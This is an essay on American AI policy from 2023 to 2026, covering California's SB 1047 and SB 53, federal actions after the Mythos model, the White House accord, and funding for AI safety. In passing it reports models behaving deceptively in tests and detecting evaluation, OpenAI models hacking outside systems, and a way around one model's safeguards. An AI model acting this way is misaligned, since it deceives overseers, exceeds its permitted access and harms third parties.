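Biden could issue the executive order without a vote in Congress. A bill, by contrast, usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Republicans controlled the House, which had no speaker for three weeks of October 2023. An election followed a year later. Several committees could also claim jurisdiction over AI, and Schumer's forums ran alongside them for most of the autumn.

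Unlike a licensing law, the order also didn't have to define how safe a model must be. Russell and Amodei had both told senators that the science for that wasn't ready. Biden could require companies to hand over whatever test results they had and tell NIST to work out better tests. But a successor could undo the order as quickly as Biden had issued it, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

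Disagreement among the witnesses explains little of the delay in Congress. In July they agreed more closely than experts on most technologies do, and the two senators in charge wrote a joint framework in six weeks. Agreement also isn't enough to pass a law. Coons pointed out in May that industry had been asking for a federal privacy law and Congress had not passed one. Senators had also regretted for years their failure to act on social media, where no warning of extinction divided them.

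Disagreement may have mattered more outside the hearing room. Open-source developers and investors opposed licences, Ng and others told senators that the extreme risks were exaggerated, and civil rights campaigners wanted bills about harms people were already suffering. Schumer tried to include all of them. A roadmap that the leaders of both camps could accept was bound to ask for research money, which nobody in the forums had much reason to oppose, and to leave compulsory tests to the committees.

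## California in 2024 and 2025: a vetoed bill and its successor

In February 2024, while the US Senate was still looking for a general approach to AI, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. It would have required developers to check their most expensive models for catastrophic risk and barred them from releasing any that were too dangerous. The scientists who testified in Washington in July 2023 had mostly agreed with one another, but several of the most famous people in AI research argued against each other over SB 1047 in national magazines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a lighter one, also by Wiener, exactly a year later.

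### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The first threshold matched the one in Biden's executive order, and the second excluded small companies and universities. Anyone who adapted a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

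The bill was about "critical harm", which meant mass casualties caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little supervision also counted, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

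Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If an "unreasonable risk" remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

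The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation hurt people, damaged property or threatened public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, on top of any damages.

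The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Opposition then grew quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator attacked the bill in open letters, and that Wiener published a reply to what he called their "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener amended the bill in mid-August on industry's advice, removing a proposed state agency and a criminal penalty for perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

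### Hinton, Bengio and Russell in favour

In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), dated 7 August, the three computer scientists and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They gave the letter to TIME first. They pointed out that the bill required no licence or official permission before training. Bengio and Russell had asked the US Senate to require licences a year earlier, so they were supporting a much weaker measure than they wanted.

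On 15 August Bengio argued for the bill in Fortune. He wrote that its requirements closely matched what leading companies had already promised the White House, and that a law would bind careless companies as well as careful ones. He said he would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was gridlocked. According to a note under the article, Senator Scott Wiener's office helped arrange it. The same day, Wiener's office issued a press release that cited the article and described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited AI researchers of all time.

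Wiener already had a bill and used the scientists to help it pass, which reverses the order in which people usually imagine influence working. Their 2023 warnings may have encouraged him to write it, but by August 2024 they were campaigning for a specific text, as policy entrepreneurs do.

In September, Hinton and employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. Among the companies, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended version was good on balance.

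### Li, Ng and LeCun against

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had advised Biden on AI, published the most influential criticism of the bill in Fortune on 6 August. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee. She thought its "kill switch" would cripple university research by deterring people from building on open-source models, which anyone can download. She called the size threshold arbitrary and said the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

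After the Assembly vote, Andrew Ng wrote in TIME that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the general-purpose technology itself. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't guarantee nobody will build the bomb. Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, wrote on X that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks. *Open Letter*, by Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia, three computer scientists with ties to Berkeley, asked Newsom for a veto and collected 228 signatures.

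Li's article spread furthest. The California Chamber of Commerce summarised it for its members the next day. Nine days after it appeared, eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. The journalist Garrison Lovely notes in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that both their letter and a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li prominently. Eight industry and policy groups then sent Newsom their own letter, and the first footnote in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* cites the congressional letter. A single scientist's article could thus reach the governor several times and look like several independent opinions.

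Lovely also points out that none of these politicians mentioned Li's start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Ng ran an investment fund for AI companies. These interests are a reason to check Li's and Ng's arguments closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

### Was the risk small, or was the bill bad?

Only some of this was reassurance about the risk itself, including LeCun's post and Ng's complaint about "fear-mongering about AI's hypothetical harms", although most of Ng's article was about how to regulate. *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the bill as based on "science fiction fantasies". Lofgren and her colleagues wrote that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios", which treats the risks as remote without quite denying them.

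Li objected to how the bill worked and did not say that catastrophe was unlikely. At least one of her objections was mistaken. The shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled, as Gary Marcus told her in *Dear Fei-Fei*, so nobody could have used it to delete a model from a student's computer. The bill also asked developers to take reasonable care, which is a much lower standard than predicting every use.

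Her concern about open-source models had more substance. The safety protocol had to deal with changes that other people might make to a model later, including removing its safeguards, and a company can't take back a model it has published. Bengio agreed that complying would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models far more advanced than those of 2024, but he thought the difficulty was justified because a dangerous model can't be recalled. They disagreed about whether making such releases harder was a defect of the bill or one of its purposes.

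Ng's motor comparison works well for deepfakes, where a law can punish the person who makes one, but less well for pathogens. Building a biological weapon is already illegal, and someone willing to do it won't obey rules about applications. Only the developer can test whether a model could help build such a weapon before anyone else has the model. No test can guarantee safety, as Ng would reply, but the bill didn't require a guarantee.

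### The veto message

Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto the bill. He gave three main reasons for his veto in the three-page *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), which named no scientist.

Newsom first objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Li had also criticised the threshold, but for nearly the opposite reason, because she feared it would one day cover universities. Newsom's point was partly sound, though it is an argument for a broader bill. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was fixed in the text, so a cheap but dangerous model would have stayed outside the law.

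His next reason was close to Ng's. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether a company used it in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The Berkeley researchers had asked for regulation "grounded in evidence", and Lofgren's group had written that methods for understanding AI risks were still in their infancy.

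Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing, although OpenAI and Lofgren wanted to leave the matter to Washington. He did not mention Li's main points, which were liability, open-source software and the kill switch. He knew the open-source argument, since he had publicly expressed concern about open-source developers earlier that month.

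The veto message contains no open reassurance, but its demand for more evidence has a similar practical effect, since it requires worried people to wait until they can prove their concerns are justified. Bengio objected that proof might come too late.

The best evidence of Li's influence is that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that she would help the state develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. She probably gave him a reason to veto the bill that came from a respected researcher rather than a company. But he also began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Powerful members of his own party and much of the technology industry opposed the bill too, so nobody can separate her influence from theirs.

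### What the experts wrote

Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They drew in people from both sides. Joseph Gonzalez, who had asked for the veto, was a senior adviser. Bengio, Lessig and Ion Stoica reviewed the March 2025 draft.

The group interpreted the governor's demand for evidence broadly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence includes predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already happened. They argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. For the state of the science, they relied on the international report that Bengio had agreed at Bletchley to lead.

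Bommasani and colleagues also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025. Some models had behaved deceptively in tests, and some could often detect that they were being tested. Bommasani and colleagues were unsure whether the most extreme fears were right, but wrote that if those fears were right, the harm from doing nothing would be "extremely high". They added that policy windows do not stay open indefinitely.

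The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, with outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. It cited the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as reasons not to rely on companies' word alone.

### SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. In July, three weeks after the experts finished, he added transparency duties for developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explained that the bill was now meant to carry out the experts' recommendations. The committee also added a requirement for yearly outside audits from 2030.

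In early September, to satisfy opponents, legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "much narrower than its predecessor". GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text that Newsom signed.

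| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write one that meets a standard of reasonable care, and follow it | Publish one of the company's own design, and follow it |
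| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | Must be possible while the developer controls the model | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
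| Cloud companies | Identify and check large customers | No duty |
| Fines | Up to 10% of training cost, then 30%, for the most serious violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights, whereas SB 53 requires this only if the theft leads to death or injury. But SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. It also makes voluntary promises enforceable by allowing fines for large developers that break their published plans, although a company can limit what it must do by promising less.

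### What the veto cost, and whether the sceptics helped

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 1047 would normally have taken effect a year earlier, so the veto delayed safety plans and incident reports by about a year. The delay was shorter for penalties, since the largest fines in SB 1047 applied only to violations from January 2026. The veto affected the law's content more than its timing, because SB 53 omits SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its audits and its shutdown requirement, and sets no date for adding them.

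SB 53 passed the Assembly by 45 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, similar to SB 1047's results the year before. The legislature had passed both bills, so the change that mattered was in the governor's decision. Newsom had chosen the experts himself, and legislators wrote into the law that his group had "recommended sound principles", so a second veto would have meant rejecting his own advisers. Li's part in the group's work also made it harder to dismiss the bill as the project of people who feared human extinction.

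But SB 53 required so little that Newsom might have signed it without the experts. By 2025 the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had both signed the 2024 letter asking for a veto, still opposed it. The law did not include audits, although the expert group had recommended outside assessment. Newsom had also complained that size thresholds miss small, specialised models. SB 53 misses them too, because it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its main duties only on companies with large revenues. He could evidently accept that flaw in a law that cost companies less.

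The sceptics therefore probably made Newsom's signature on SB 53 easier and more certain, while the bill's lighter duties made it possible. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had less to do with SB 53 than with the vetoed bill. In an open letter, they and others backed a different California bill, SB 813, as the best-designed model yet. It had not become law when Newsom signed SB 53.

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, despite federal attempts to override state AI laws. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027, so as of late 2026, the public still has no official account of what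 developers have reported.

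## Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report on frontier models. By December 2026 his officials had asked companies for early access to new models, forced one company to withdraw two of them, and agreed dates by which six companies would hire outside auditors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave much the same warnings throughout, so their message can't by itself explain why federal policy turned away from oversight and then back towards it.

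### The turn away from safety

Expert reassurance doesn't explain the revocation either. Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which Republicans accused of hindering innovation in their July 2024 platform. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, quotes the platform in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The decision to repeal the order was therefore at least six months old when Trump took office.

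On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at a summit in Paris by saying he was there to talk about opportunity rather than AI safety, the subject of the Bletchley summit. He went on to say that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports.

For the same meeting, 96 experts led by Bengio had prepared a careful review of the science, which governments had agreed at Bletchley to produce. They published it on 29 January as the first International AI Safety Report. They found that general-purpose AI was already helping criminals commit fraud, but disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of it. They described an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who wait for proof may act too late, and officials who act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless.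 They recommended no particular policy. Two days before the report came out, American technology shares had fallen sharply because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that nearly matched American ones at a much lower price. The release gave officials who already saw AI as a race with China another reason to think so.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the U.S. AI Safety Institute open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security, so the government retained most of the testing capacity that Biden's officials had built up.

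### Two Senate hearings, two years apart

R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares two Senate hearings. At the first, in May 2023, witnesses proposed licences and a new agency. Ted Cruz chaired the second, "Winning the AI Race", on 8 May 2025, and wanted to remove restraints on the industry and beat China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, now said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

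The institute, which favours free markets, thinks that Altman and other company heads changed their position partly because the White House had. OpenAI had already opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, before the election, so the White House's change is at most part of the reason. Company heads may ask for whatever suits their firms under the current government. If so, their requests for regulation in 2023 were weaker evidence of real fear than many senators assumed.

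The comparison also exaggerates the Senate's change of mind, because different committees, controlled by different parties, held the two hearings. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who ran the 2023 hearing, introduced a bill that would have required developers of the most advanced models to submit them to the Department of Energy for evaluation.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

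In 2025 some officials went further and said the warnings had been wrong. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X in August that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the people giving the warnings had expected one company's model to improve itself and leave every rival behind, but the leading models had ended up with similar abilities. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea that general AI was imminent had been "effectively proven wrong". In October Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would benefit it.

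Sacks had a point about the scenario he described, since no company had pulled far ahead. But Hinton had said in 2023 that machines might outsmart people in 5 to 20 years, and two years was too short to refute that forecast. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had warned mainly that AI would help people attack others, a risk that doesn't depend on one company pulling ahead.

Officials could also find support in a more careful argument, the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compared AI to electricity and argued that new methods may appear quickly, but useful products take longer, and organisations take longer still to reorganise around them. They therefore expected AI to change the economy over decades, leaving people time to keep control through ordinary means such as audits and monitoring. They opposed licences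 and other attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, and preferred making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

The essay came out three months after the revocation, so it could only support a decision already made. Narayanan and Kapoor still saw a role for government, and wanted public money for research on AI's risks and better monitoring of its failures.

### Overriding the states

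With no federal AI law expected, state legislators had become the most active regulators. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the R Street Institute, supporters feared that differing state rules would be costly and would hold American companies back in competition with China.

The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. This was the most lopsided vote on AI oversight in the period, but it is weak evidence that senators were worried about catastrophic risk. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Amodei had called the ban too blunt in the New York Times, but senators didn't need his argument because their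 own governors were calling them to object.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

### How AI becomes partisan

A survey taken before ChatGPT suggests that the parties once had more in common. In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. The sample was 65% Republican, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and people who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't.

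Of those who replied, 65% thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern that innovators should take more seriously. The parties disagreed about methods, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight.

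Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, and identified four things that can turn AI into a party issue:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tool they propose;
- who takes part in the debate;
- which established policy area the issue gets attached to.

In Idaho, a bill on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend struggled while its supporters talked about racial bias. After they rewrote it to require only transparency, the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

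The study also offers some evidence on how much scientists can influence AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as sources of advice on AI, but the two parties were equally willing to consult academics about its ethical risks and about security. In 2021, no academic testified on a Colorado bill on AI in insurance pricing, and legislators split along party lines. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill restricting facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for it. These are only two bills, and they differed in other ways. Ten insurance industry associations fought the first, while only two witnesses opposed the second.

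None of the questions was about human extinction or loss of control, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. Still, the four triggers fit what happened in Washington. Biden's order became a partisan measure, so its opponents had reason to repeal it whatever the experts said. When oversight returned in 2026, Trump's officials attached it to cyber defence, where Republicans are comfortable with a strong government.

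### A call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The ban went much further than the six-month pause the institute had called for in 2023, and the federal government was by then far less willing to regulate AI.

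The federal government did not act on the statement, and seven weeks later Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The statement may have mattered more for its other signers, who included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bannon also took part in a campaign aimed directly at the President, described below.

Bengio's panel published a second International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The report sorted the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and harm to society, such as mass unemployment. That summer, the Center for American Progress used this classification to explain the risks to its readers. By then, Trump's officials had started to worry about one of these risks for their own reasons.

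### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company said it was too dangerous for public release and shared it with the government and a limited group of American companies. Federal policy then changed quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| Early May | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | National security |
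| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 invites companies to give the government early access to models | "New national security considerations" |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | A way round one model's safeguards |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord on safety controls | The industry's ability to police itself |
| 3 December | Deadlines for carrying out the accord | None beyond the accord |

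The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* traces the change to a White House briefing and a follow-up call in April. Vance, who had mocked hand-wringing about AI safety fourteen months earlier, told the heads of the largest AI companies that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already warning bank executives. Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, doesn't usually work on AI policy, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent's concerns about the financial sector won her over.

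Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, gave the clearest statement about the cause. On 6 May he said that the White House was considering an order under which models would go through a process "just like an FDA drug", and that "Mythos is the first". Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials were talking about immediate threats to security rather than existential danger.

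Officials had good reason to distrust Anthropic. In February 2026, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models because the company wouldn't let the government use them for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Officials still believed what Anthropic said about Mythos, probably because the government had the model and they could see for themselves what it did. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was almost as capable. In 2023, by contrast, senators had heard about future dangers from people they admired.

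Anthropic's disclosure was still a kind of warning, and holding the model back cost the company sales, though it also brought a great deal of publicity. Earlier warnings had helped too, because CAISI existed as a result of the Biden government's response to them in 2023. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so what Kingdon would call a solution was already available when the problem arose.

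### The order Trump postponed

Trump invited technology executives to the White House on 21 May 2026 to watch him sign an executive order on AI testing, then called it off while some of them were still travelling. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all phoned Trump. Sacks, who had left his post in March, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

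Their case concerned speed and China more than whether the danger was real. Sacks played down the danger on a podcast, saying people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", but he agreed that everyone should use the new tools to strengthen their defences. He told Fox Business that the real issue was the Chinese models that would have the same abilities within about six months, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Meanwhile, Bessent was privately alarmed at how slowly the order was moving.

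That week Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists pushed the other way, signing an open letter that urged the President to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The institute campaigns for these measures, so its figures warrant some caution, but they are consistent with other polls that Kahn describes.

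Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days late. The draft had offered the government access up to 90 days before release. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), shortens this to up to 30 days and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The lobbying therefore changed the order's content much more than its timing.

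The order does not mention any scientist, open letter or international report. The National Security Agency decides which models it covers, based on their "advanced cyber capabilities". A model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a pathogen or because it resisted human control, though Biden's rule had included both dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security, and notes that companies can weaken the system by declining to take part.

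### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department came close to imposing it on Anthropic by ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

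The warning that set this off reached officials before any newspaper reported it. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, passed the finding to officials. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

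In a Facebook post quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Yann LeCun blamed the order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Amodei had written earlier that month that government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found that it posed unacceptable risks. But he had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism, and officials have cited the Amazon report, not his essay, as a reason for the order.

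Officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes most AI regulation, said that the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". Later events make this explanation less complete. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Commerce Department relaxed its restrictions on Mythos 5. Both Anthropic models were available again by 1 July, and OpenAI got permission for a wider release that month.

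Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. The arrangement is roughly what Bengio and Russell asked the Senate for in 2023, but without the published rules, the independent agency or the act of Congress.

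### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (by then part of Musk's SpaceX) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", adopting a term Hinton and Bengio had used a year earlier for something they wanted to prohibit.

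*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which included OpenAI's models hacking into outside systems. This is a better explanation than those of Trump, who credited the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and Sacks, who credited Trump. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence, which suggests that voters mattered as well. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

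The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have independent board members meet to review its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. California's legislators had dropped outside audits from SB 53, so this promise is the closest American policy has come to requiring such audits of every leading developer.

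### Insiders

While Altman was giving a speech on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings from inside the company months before its models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings, like the Amazon researcher's finding, came from people with direct knowledge. The researcher's finding had reached the Cabinet and led to an order against Anthropic because Amazon's chief executive took it to the government. OpenAI's executives had no similar reason to report on their own products.

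On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

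Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company can have good reasons to control confidential information, but it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. The dismissals came ten days after OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators check its work. Evaluators learn a lot from staff who feel free to talk, but the law gives those staff limited help. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic risk to their managers or to public officials, but it doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR.

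## How quickly funders responded

Donors can act on a warning without a vote or a committee hearing, so their money for AI safety research should follow scientists' statements sooner than laws do. Private money often came quickly, but some funders had made up their minds before the famous warnings appeared, and one had already funded the group that would publish the best known of them.

### Musk's ten million dollars

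In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and released its open letter on AI research. On 15 January, at most two weeks later, Elon Musk announced he would give the institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said he agreed.

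Musk had already called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the previous October. When CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, announced the gift, it described him as one of its advisers and noted that he had attended the conference. The letter may have determined when he gave and to whom, but it didn't change his view. The institute that wrote the letter also received the money.

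Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, then added $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, it had helped the institute assess the proposals and gave the money because there were more good ones than Musk's donation would cover. More than 300 groups had applied (Carrier Management, 2015). On 1 July the institute chose 37 teams to share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). That sum was less than 1% of what the federal government spent on unclassified AI research that year.

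### The intervals

For money announced after 2022, the intervals in the table start from the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. The one exception is money announced before both the statement and the pause letter, for which the interval is measured from the letter. Counting everything from the pause letter would add two months to the later intervals.

| Funder | Warning or appeal | Money announced | Interval | Amount | Reason given |
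|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Open letter, January 2015 | 15 January 2015 | Two weeks at most | $10 million | Leading researchers had called AI safety important |
| Open Philanthropy | Open letter, January 2015 | By 1 July 2015 | Under 6 months | $1.2 million | More good proposals than money |
| US National Science Foundation | Pause letter, March 2023 | 27 February 2023 | Money came first | $20 million | AI was entering high-stakes settings |
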